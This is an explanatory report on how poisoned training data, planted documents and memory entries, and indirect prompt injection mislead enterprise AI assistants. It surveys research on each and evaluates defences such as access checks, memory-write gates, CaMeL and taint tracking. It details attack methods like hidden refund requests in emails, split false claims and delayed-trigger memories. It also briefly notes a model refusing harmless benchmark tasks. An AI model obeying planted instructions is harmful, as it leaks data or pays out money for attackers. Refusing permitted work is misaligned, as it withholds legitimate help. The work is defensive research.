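A company that licenses a model can ask the supplier where the pretraining data came from and how it was screened, but it can't verify much of the answer. Switching to another model may end the immediate danger long before the supplier repairs the original. Switching is easier if the company has already tested a replacement with its own documents and software.

Buying an unfamiliar model because it scores well is risky. Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned agents did about as well on standard benchmarks as agents fine-tuned on clean data, and their normal replies contained no mention of the theft. A monitor that inspected each action before the agent carried it out caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. Every attack in that test used the same malicious command, so the monitor might miss others. But anyone running an agent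 can use such a monitor, even without access to the weights.

A company has much more control when it fine-tunes a model itself. It can record who supplied each example, limit who may add or change examples, and keep the earlier weights so it can undo the training. If it buys 1,000 examples from each of five suppliers, one dishonest supplier could provide enough poison for an attack like the one Pallakonda and colleagues tested, even if the other 80% of the data is clean.

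In all these experiments, the researchers planted the poison themselves, so the results don't show how often commercial models contain it. A licensed model's training data counts as part of the model, so a company can't reduce this risk by cleaning up its own documents.

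## Attacks through retrieved documents and stored memories

An outsider can make a company's assistant misbehave by putting text where the assistant will read it, such as in an email, on a web page or in a shared document. The attacker doesn't need to change the model's training data.

This works because a language model, unlike an ordinary program, doesn't keep its instructions separate from the data it processes. In an ordinary program, a command typed into the name field of a payroll form normally just produces an odd name. Dash and colleagues explain that a language model processes everything as a single sequence of tokens, with no structural difference between the company's standing instructions, the employee's question and the text of a retrieved email. The harness can label the email as untrusted, but the label is just more text in the same sequence. Training a model to ignore instructions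 in text labelled this way makes it less likely to follow a planted instruction but can't guarantee that it won't.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a customer's email might contain a hidden request for a $2,000 refund, addressed to AI assistants. An employee asks the assistant only to summarize the email, but if the model treats the hidden request as an instruction, it may issue the refund.

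In 2025, the company Aim Security found that this could happen in a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, through a flaw called EchoLeak. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot could then leak internal information when the employee later asked it about something else. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. Anyone can add text to a mailbox by sending an email, so a company can't protect this kind of corpus simply by controlling who may write to it.

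Planted text can also do harm without giving instructions. If it states a false refund limit, the model may repeat the limit while doing what the employee asked. Teaching models to ignore instructions in documents doesn't help here, because a model that answers from documents has to use the facts in them.

### Planted documents

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of corpus poisoning. The researchers chose a wrong answer to each of 100 factual questions and planted five short texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Systems using GPT-4 or PaLM 2, leading models at the time, gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions.

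For a planted text to work, the retriever must select it and it must lead the model to the wrong answer. Texts written only to be retrieved worked for 3% of the questions, while texts that stated the falsehood, with no effort to improve their ranking, worked for 69%.

The 97% depended on conditions that favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five passages per question, and on average 96% of them were planted, so the model saw almost nothing that contradicted the false answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that such attacks work only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the search results.

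Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reused the PoisonedRAG passages with Llama-3-8B, a small older model. With five planted passages, 96 of 100 answers contained the attacker's false answer, and with one, 60 did. But a second language model judged that only 35 of the 100 answers endorsed the falsehood, and gave no clear verdict on nine others. An answer such as "one document gives $2,000, but the others contradict it" counts as a successful attack if the test only checks for "$2,000". Zou and colleagues had also used that kind of test, and people who checked their results mostly agreed with it, probably because the model had so little correct evidence to set against the planted texts.

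Attacks designed for simple systems can also fail in more realistic ones. Many companies split documents into fragments and have a second model reorder the search results. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that these steps made existing attacks much less effective, but an attack adapted to them did substantially better. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker prepared for a different system.

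In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) ran GPT-5-mini in four systems to measure how much the rest of the system matters when the model stays the same. For each question, Korn planted one document written to cast doubt on the sources that contradicted it. The attack worked for 81.9% of questions in the simplest system, which searches once and answers, and for 24.4% in a system that lets the model examine a large body of material on the topic piece by piece. Both systems answered about 92% of questions correctly without an attack, so testing only ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this difference. Korn included only questions for which an ordinary search found correct evidence, and the results may differ where that evidence is missing.

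### False claims that strong models accept

*DRNoise* (2026) tested newer models on 100 research tasks that required working out an answer from business records. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and also made all its March deliveries on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, but no single document names it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that named the wrong supplier. It contained no instructions, and all the correct records stayed in the corpus.

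| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Solved tasks on which the model then gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four stronger models lost 66 to 88 percentage points. They often found correct records but answered from the false document without comparing the two. The harness made some difference. GPT-5.4 lost 66 points in this test but 48 in another research system.

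Stronger models did not make up for bad data here. If they had, the gap between the two accuracy columns should have shrunk as models improved. The gap was only 7 points for the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, because it solved few tasks to begin with. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 resisted the false document more often than the other two strong models, but both still gave the false answer to most of the tasks they had been able to solve.

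The paper includes a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose an agent needs m more steps to find the records that disprove a false claim, and at each step there is a chance s that it stops and accepts the claim. It then gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of five steps, it fails 67% of the time, even if it always answers correctly once it has the disproof. It is therefore more likely to accept a direct answer when checking that answer takes many steps. Every task in *DRNoise* requires this kind of long check, so the results probably overstate the danger for a question like the refund limit, which a current policy answers in one sentence.

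False database entries can also mislead models. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted some in a production database of about 42 million entries describing a large body of software. In one case, they recorded a safety check that the software didn't have. An agent that had earlier said it couldn't confirm any protection then concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

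The researchers also tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When directed to the relevant entries, the models accepted false security claims in all 269 valid trials. With open-ended requests, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false data when the researchers pasted it into the prompt, but always did when it came from a database tool. A company that tests an assistant by pasting in bad records could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

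This attack required permission to change the database. In the system Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied, the AI tools connected through a shared session that didn't enforce each user's rights, so anyone logged in could alter entries. Poor control over write access, a failure of data governance, made the attack possible, and none of the nine models compensated for it when asked directly.

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, help explain when a better model makes a difference. They gave AI security agents false guides to hacking exercises. The agents could reject a false claim if code they could inspect contradicted it. Some claims that required background knowledge to check fooled Claude Opus 4 but not the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Claims about outside software that the agents couldn't inspect fooled both. When the researchers withheld correct guides, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0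 Pro each adopted the false claim in all nine exercises they attempted. The samples are small, but the results fit the earlier example of the undated refund policy, which no model could identify as out of date without other records.

### How a planted memory takes effect

A planted document affects an answer only when the system retrieves it. If the assistant saves what it read as a memory, the text can influence later sessions after the original document is gone. Four things must happen first. The system has to write the planted text to memory, keep it, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. The chance of harm is

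P(harm) = P(written) × P(kept) × P(retrieved) × P(acted on)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With chances of 80%, 90%, 50% and 30%, the attack affects a later task about 11% of the time. The model has most influence over the first and last steps, while the memory system largely determines the two in between.

An attacker can try to use any of the four ways assistants store memories. He can plant a direct request to remember something, or a false fact that fits a standing instruction to save relevant information. He can also try to get a claim into the harness's summary of a long session, or add a harmful step to a task that the assistant turns into a reusable procedure. Adding a harmful step may be the most damaging of these attacks, because a procedure determines what the assistant does. Each run without an error can also make the step look tested.

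Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 such attacks, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They counted an attack as successful once the planted instruction got into memory, which happened in 34.25% of cases with OpenClaw and 66.67% with HERMES, an average of 50.46%. They then made a related request in a new session. The stored instruction influenced the response in 17.40% of these cases with OpenClaw and 64.70% with HERMES.

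Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the agents themselves. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent searches it. Saving and loading more information also helps an assistant with long tasks, so making memory safer could make it less useful.

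Dash and colleagues trace the attacks to nine weaknesses:

| Where the weakness lies | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Model (2) | Fails to separate instructions from data; loses track of which source a statement came from |
| Prompts (2) | Vague rules about what to save; summaries made without regard to source |
| System architecture (5) | No check before saving; one context for all sources; outsiders can influence when summaries happen; no inspection of new procedures; later revisions build on a poisoned procedure |

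Seven of the nine weaknesses are outside the model, but this count doesn't measure the model's share of the problem because it depends on how finely someone divides the weaknesses. Dash and colleagues describe the lack of inspection for new procedures as structurally equivalent to the lack of a check before saving, so another researcher might have counted the two as one. Attacks also typically need several weaknesses at once. An attack that relies on both the model's confusion and a missing check might fail if either were fixed, so assigning it to just one would be arbitrary. Measuring each weakness's importance would require fixing them in turn and counting how many attacks still worked. MPBench used only one model, so it can't show how many attacks a better model would stop.

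### Five memory systems under the same attack

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems by following planted text from storage to action. They built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 simulated tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. In each run, they planted one text in something the agent read, usually during the first task, and counted how many later tasks included the unwanted action, such as sending an email or transferring $10.

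The table shows results for five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The first four columns of figures cover ordinary attacks on sequences of similar tasks:

| Memory system | Runs in which the text was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
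| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

With four of the five systems, when the agent retrieved the planted text, it followed it about 23% of the time, so most of the difference between those four comes from how often they retrieved the text. Graphiti keeps a record of each session but returns only short facts it has extracted. In one banking run, its store contained the planted text word for word, but the search results left it out. Mem0 stored the text less often, perhaps because it too extracts facts but discards the rest.

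For the optimized attacks, a language model revised the planted text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and results from a separate practice environment. With Letta, this tripled the share of tasks affected, mainly because the agent followed the planted text 64% of the time instead of 24%. A test with a fixed set of attacks can therefore make a memory system look much safer than it is against an attacker who adapts.

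Like accidental errors, poisoned memories spread when an agent acts on one and saves a record of the session. With A-MEM, in 40% of the tasks where the agent retrieved poisoned memories, at least one was a copy written after the original attack. Optimized attacks raised this to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

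The attacks did much less harm when the memory already held many harmless conversations. In these tests, the agent started with about 48 ordinary conversations in memory and then did a mixture of all four kinds of task. The share of later tasks affected was 5.3% with Memora, 4.7% with A-MEM, 2.6% with Mem0, 1.5% with Graphiti and zero with Letta. The planted text had to compete with many more memories for a place in the context. An assistant may therefore be most vulnerable when it is new, but old memories don't fully protect it, since four of the five systems still let some attacks through.

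Yang and colleagues repeated the optimized attacks with three other models. These are the shares of later tasks affected:

| Memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 33.9% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 4.9% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 2.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 48.7% | 38.8% | 31.7% |

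Graphiti was lowest with every model, but the order of the others changed. Letta was the worst of the five with GPT-5.6-Luna and the third worst with GPT-5.4-mini. By the same calculation used for models and retrievers, about 65% of the variation in this table is due to the memory system, 12% to the model, and 23% to their interaction and noise.

That appears to be strong evidence that the memory system matters more than the model, but it has several limits. None of the four models is its developer's most capable, so the comparison may miss much of the difference between models. Yang and colleagues developed the attacks against GPT-5.6-Luna, which may explain why it had the highest average. They also changed two models at once, because the memory systems themselves use a language model to extract and organize information. Upgrading only the agent's model, or only the one that writes memories,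 could have quite a different effect. Memory systems also involve both design and governance. Graphiti did well because of its design, specifically what its search returns, and nobody had applied governance measures such as labelling the planted text as untrusted or restricting who could write it.

### How much models differ in resistance

*MemoryDojo* also measured how often the agent obeyed the planted text in the session where it first read it. GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash obeyed 17% to 18% of the time on average across the five versions of the attack, and GPT-5.4-mini obeyed 57% of the time. But GPT-5.4-mini ran without the extra reasoning that the other three used before acting, which may explain the gap just as well as the difference in weights does.

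Yet GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected model in later sessions with four of the five memory systems. A model that easily obeys instructions in an email won't necessarily act on them a week later, so companies that choose a model by its score on ordinary injection tests could misjudge the risk from memory.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested five models on 15 scenarios with poisoned documents in the context. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 14 with Llama 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of safety violations, at one in 15. But the questions were requests for help with things like bypassing a login system, so a model could score well by refusing them without noticing anything wrong with the documents. The test therefore measures how models respond to harmful requests more than how they respond when an employee asks an innocent question and the retrieved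 answer is poisoned.

More capable models aren't always more resistant to these attacks. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, in which attackers altered the descriptions of an agent's tools, and more capable models were more likely to be misled. A model that follows instructions well may also follow planted ones well, unless its developer has trained it to distinguish them from legitimate ones.

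The evidence suggests that the choice of model matters most when planted text contains an instruction or contradicts something the model can check, and least when a plausible false fact is the only evidence available. All these tests used earlier or smaller models than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the differences among today's leading models could be larger or smaller.

### Low rates and repeated attempts

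As the earlier example of a model that resists 99% of attempts showed, an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed eventually. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each malicious email has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that receives 100,000 malicious emails a year and wants to keep the yearly risk of a successful attack below 5% needs the attacker's success rate to be no higher than about one in two million per email. A benchmark with a few thousand cases can't measure a rate that low.

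Attempts aren't always independent. A 1% success rate could mean that every planted text works one time in 100, or that one text in 100 works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, resending a text that failed achieves nothing. But an attacker who tries 100 different texts has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, which he can then reuse against other companies with the same system. He may be able to test the texts on his own copy of the system or his own account, where the victim can't see the failures.

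In *MemoryDojo*, with Memora and a long harmless history, the attack affected just 5.3% of later tasks, but it affected at least one task in 45% of the runs. A company that looked only at the rate per task would have greatly underestimated how many users were affected. The formula is only approximate, and gives about 59% here, because it assumes that every later task carries an independent 5.3% risk. The successes were probably concentrated in certain runs.

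An attacker also needs fewer successes against a system with memory. If one stored instruction has an independent 5% chance of affecting each later task, there is a 92% chance that it will affect at least one of the next 50, even if the attacker sends nothing else.

People are already trying these attacks on real products. Dash and colleagues list demonstrations or incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on what they called AI recommendation poisoning, in which someone plants lasting instructions in an assistant's memory for commercial gain. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues classify this as an attack found "in the wild", whereas most of the others they reviewed had appeared only in laboratories or demonstrations.

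Commercial attackers don't need to choose a particular victim. If a company hides a recommendation for its products in a web page, 10,000 assistants read the page, and one in 1,000 stores the recommendation, about ten assistants will have a biased memory. Their users may have little reason to suspect anything, because a recommendation for a real product can look like ordinary advice.

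## Design choices that limit the harm bad data can do

Any assistant that reads email or the web will encounter some planted text. A company can still limit the harm by controlling which documents the model sees, what the system remembers and which actions it allows. Some of these controls are ordinary code, while others rely on a language model's judgement. The way to tell them apart is to check whether a control would still work with a model that obeys every instruction it reads. If it would, the company can keep relying on it after changing models.

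### Checking access before the model sees a document

An insurance officer is allowed to read claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this example to compare three ways to enforce such a rule. Metadata filtering stores access rights with each fragment of a document, and the search skips fragments she isn't allowed to read. Namespace separation keeps restricted documents in a separate collection. Post-retrieval filtering lets the search return everything, then removes forbidden fragments before they reach the model. The third method is the easiest to build but is not enough on its own, because if the filter fails, forbidden fragments reach the model.

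Filtering the finished answer is weaker still, because the model has already used the forbidden claim. A filter for the number 4472 would miss "a neighbour's claim was rejected for arson last week". *Permit* (2026) points out that models can recombine or infer information in ways that get past both document filters and redaction of the answer. A check before retrieval is simpler, since it only has to compare the officer's rights with the claim's label.

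The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports a test in which access checks inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two leaks, which proves little by itself. A better reason to trust the method is that the database never returns the forbidden rows. By contrast, *ARBITER* (2025) used language models to enforce employees' roles and reached 85% accuracy, which the paper describes as too low for deployment.

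A check in code works even if the model obeys every instruction it is given, because the model can't reveal a document it never received. But the check depends on correct labels and working software, and the software can fail, as it did when Copilot mishandled confidential emails. A change in policy can also mean relabeling every fragment, and separate collections need duplicates of shared documents.

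Access checks exclude more documents when several people will read the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues for deterministic checks in such settings. Suppose an assistant drafts an email to four people, each of whom may read 80% of the company's documents. If each person's access is independent of the others', only about 41% of the documents are open to all four, and the assistant would have to write the email without the rest.

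Access checks also don't stop malicious instructions in a document that the user is allowed to read, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes. A customer's email containing the hidden request for a $2,000 refund would pass the check, because the employee is allowed to read it.

### Labels and rules for conflicting sources

Once documents carry labels for owner, source and date, the harness can apply a rule when two documents conflict. For refund limits, a document from the policy's owner could override any other document, and the newer of two documents from that owner could override the older. If neither step resolves the conflict, a person decides. The harness needs to check the owner before the date, because if the newest document always took precedence, an email planted yesterday would override the June policy.

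Code can apply this rule by removing the losing document before the model sees it, which would work even with a model that follows whatever documents it is given. Showing the model both documents with their labels and letting it choose is more flexible, but research reviewed by Ross and colleagues found that models largely ignore signs of credibility.

Labels show where a claim came from, not whether it is true. The policy's owner can make a mistake, and an attacker who takes over an employee's account also gains the trust attached to it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a retriever that gave more weight to reliable sources. This weighting reduced the share of corrupted responses from 51.7% to 17.0% when the attacker had split a false claim across several memories, but only from 45.4% to 43.7% when the claim was in a single memory. A split claim may be easier to stop because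 the attack usually needs several pieces to reach the model together.

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners published *AI Data Security*, which covers data used to train and operate AI systems. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it focuses on the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift, and its ten steps begin with verifying sources. Data drift is change over time in the data a system receives, which is one reason to record dates as well as origins. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

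### Gates on memory writes

A gate checks a new memory before later sessions can use it. Gao and colleagues tested such gates on 1,227 cases with ten models and three kinds of memory. In the simplest attack, one entry contains the false claim that a company's software has moved to a new address, which the attacker controls. In the second, the attacker spreads the claim over three conversations, first mentioning that there are two environments for running the software, then that the new one is faster, and finally giving its address. In the third, the entry has no effect until a certain task comes up. An example is a rule to send an outsider a hidden copy of the month-end financial report.

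The table shows how often the model gave the response the attacker wanted, averaged over the ten models:

| Defence | One false entry | Claim split across entries | Entry that waits for a task | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model judges each entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
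| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check prevented 89% of the corruption from single false entries, but only 56% from split claims and 64% from entries that take effect later. A filter that examines one entry at a time has no basis for rejecting part of a split claim, such as "the new environment is faster". Gao and colleagues describe both kinds of failure as structural blind spots of checking at the time of writing, but that description fits split claims better. A delayed entry, such as a rule to copy financial reports to an outsider, is already suspicious when the system saves it, and the language model judge stopped more of these entries than the consistency check did.

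Changing the model made much less difference than adding a gate. Without a defence, the attacks worked 54.7% of the time on GPT-4o, the least affected model, and 66.9% of the time on GPT-5, the most affected. The consistency check lowered the overall average success rate from 62.6% to 20.1%. These are older models, and newer ones may resist the attacks better.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) measured a gate's drawbacks as well as its protection against attacks. They simulated office assistants that read emails and calendar invitations, using five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, about 60% of the attacks changed the assistant's behaviour. Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three versions of a gate and an optional second check when the assistant retrieves a memory.

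In the middle version, a language model scores each proposed entry from 0 to 1 on four qualities, and code combines the scores:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The gate saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. An email from a client has an origin score of 0.5, and one from an untrusted sender 0.2. An instruction from an untrusted sender therefore has a vulnerability of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the gate rejects it.

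But if a stranger writes that a colleague's email address has changed, the vulnerability is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, even though confidential emails could go to an attacker if the address is false. A false fact always scores zero. The gate may still reject such entries as useless, but this weakness probably helps explain why the middle version let through 70% to 84% of the poisoned entries with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

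In the strictest version, one model checks each entry against seven questions, including whether it could do harm or contradicts other memories, and a second model looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. This gate admitted an average of 15% of the poisoned entries with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the check at retrieval brought the attack success rate below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. This defence clearly depends on the model, since one that obeyed instructions in the entries would be useless for screening them.

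With the memory system A-Mem, the strictest gate or the retrieval check reduced usefulness only slightly, typically lowering the score for matching the correct answer by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Torres and colleagues measured this on a simulated five-day week, so losses could be larger over a year of real work. The attackers in their tests also didn't know about the defence. The researchers tried another defence, in which ChatGPT looked for prompt injections, but changing only the wording of the attacks was enough to defeat it. ChatGPT caught 85% of the attacks written as commands but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests.

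Typed entries rely less on judgement. If the field "contract type" accepts only "Plus" or "basic", nobody can store an instruction in it, whatever the model does. Zha and Wang (2026) use a similar rule in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* to keep free-form summaries out of trusted memory. An attacker can still store a false "Plus", and the system loses any useful information that doesn't fit a field.

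A gate can also hold a new entry in quarantine, where the retriever can't find it, until a person or a second source confirms it. Human approval doesn't depend on the model, but it takes time. If an assistant proposes 200 memories a day, reviewing them at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes, and the reviewer will probably start approving entries without reading them. It makes more sense to reserve human approval for entries that could do serious harm, such as bank details and reusable procedures. Approving entries one by one has the same weakness against split claims as an automatic filter.

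Making memories expire limits how long a bad one can do harm. In the earlier example, a poisoned memory with a 5% chance of affecting each task had a 92% chance of affecting at least one of the next 50. If it expires after ten tasks, the chance falls to 40%. Harmless memories expire too, so expiry suits temporary notes better than records of a customer's allergies.

Rollback removes bad entries after someone discovers them. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from what the model had retrieved, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct. But they knew which entries to remove. A company needs a record of every write, including later memories that the assistant based on a bad entry. Otherwise copies may survive, like those that spread in *MemoryDojo*. Code can do both expiry and rollback, so neither depends on the model.

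### Keeping instructions and data apart

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that a model can't reliably ignore instructions in the text it reads. It therefore divides the work between two models. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find the notes from Tuesday's meeting and email a summary to Julie:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and emails the summary to Julie.
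2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planner.
3. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
4. The interpreter tags the summary with where its content came from and who may read it. Before sending the email, it checks the company's policy, for example whether Julie may read the notes.

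If an attacker has added "also send this to me" to the notes, the second model may be misled, but the program has no step that sends a second email. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, explains that an injection can change only the value of a variable. The attacker can therefore still make the summary false. If the employee had asked the assistant to email "whoever the notes mention", the attacker could also change the recipient, and only the policy check could stop the email.

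Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They compared it with Randori, a successor they built. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
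| Randori, policy checks on | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

The policy checks nearly halved CaMeL's usefulness and stopped very few additional attacks. The test has only 16 different tasks, so the percentages are imprecise, but CaMeL also scored 37.5% with another model when the checks were on. About two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never use. Planning before reading generally stops these attacks, even without policy checks.

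One exception showed that the separation depended on the planner writing a sensible program. The task told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. With the checks off, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, which gave control back to the attacker.

Randori remains more useful because its planner may "endorse" untrusted data, marking it as acceptable for a particular action. In both successful attacks, the user asked the assistant to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Separating instructions from data can't solve this, because the user did want the assistant to act on the file. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but also can't do the task when nobody has tampered with the file.

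Garby and colleagues proved that if a plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised model can't get past the checks on the tools. The proof assumes that developers label data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks data. For example, a program can set a variable to "rich" and change it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged, so CaMeL treats it as public even though it reveals that the balance is high.

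Connecting several protected agents can create a new vulnerability. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled the text safely, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so it added the email to its program.

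Multi-CaMeL sends the instruction and the data separately, and the receiving planner sees only the instruction. Across five models, ordinary attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. These tests used no policy checks, so they don't show how well the system protects data from misuse within a legitimate plan.

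CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent must plan before seeing the data. If an email turns out to refer to an attachment, an ordinary agent can open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for that. In a test of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because the planner has to write whole programs.

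### Limiting actions after untrusted reading

A simpler approach lets the model read anything but restricts what it can do afterwards. In Zha and Wang's version, once an agent reads untrusted content, the software marks it as contaminated and blocks high-risk actions, such as sending messages, running programs or changing trusted memory, until a procedure outside the model clears the mark. The software also labels everything a contaminated agent writes. An agent with dangerous powers can't load a labelled file back into its context, so planted text can't return through the agent's own notes.

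Permanent restrictions are a poor substitute. When Zha and Wang switched off messaging in one agent framework, planted text could no longer spread to other agents, but it stayed in the agent's files. When they switched off file writing instead, the text could spread but not persist. Switching off both stopped the attack but also kept the agent from doing its ordinary work.

The full defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated on that framework. They report that normal work continued, but give no completion rates and haven't published how much the defence slows the agent. They also prove that planted text can't persist and spread if the software monitors every read and labels everything derived from untrusted content. The proof doesn't assume the model resists manipulation, so the guarantee would hold even for the obedient model.

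Once the refund assistant has read the customer's email, it can't issue a refund, even if the customer is owed one. The company could have it pass only a customer number and an amount to separate payment software, which looks up the limit in the official policy. A hidden request for $2,000 would then fail, although a Plus customer might still get up to $500 he wasn't owed. An assistant that reads email all day would need a fresh session for each message, or it would be permanently restricted.

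### Whether better models make the controls unnecessary

Critics can argue that these controls make assistants less useful now and will soon be obsolete. Tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues give this objection some support. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, while none of the 949 succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5. Adding CaMeL made GPT-5.5 less useful without measurably improving its security.

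But 949 failed attacks are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, which is far too high for a company that receives thousands of malicious emails a year. The test also used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the zero success rate as a sign of general resistance, and cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested.

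Some controls interfere less with the work of better models. In the maintenance test, CaMeL reduced task completion by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, compared with 21.6 for all five, probably because stronger models write better plans. Relying on a model's own caution can also block harmless work. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless AgentDojo tasks, possibly because it recognised the setting as a test of attacks.

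A loss of 13 points may still be too much for an assistant that only answers questions from public documents. Suppose another assistant handles 1,000 payments a month, and with CaMeL, employees have to process 134 more of them at $5 each. CaMeL then costs $670 a month, so it roughly pays for itself if it prevents one $2,000 fraud every three months.

The objection is strongest against filters that look for particular wording, since both attackers and models change. Access rights are the least open to it, because even a more intelligent model can't work out on its own who is allowed to read claim 4472. Gates that use a model as a judge may improve with better models, but a company should retest them whenever it changes that model.
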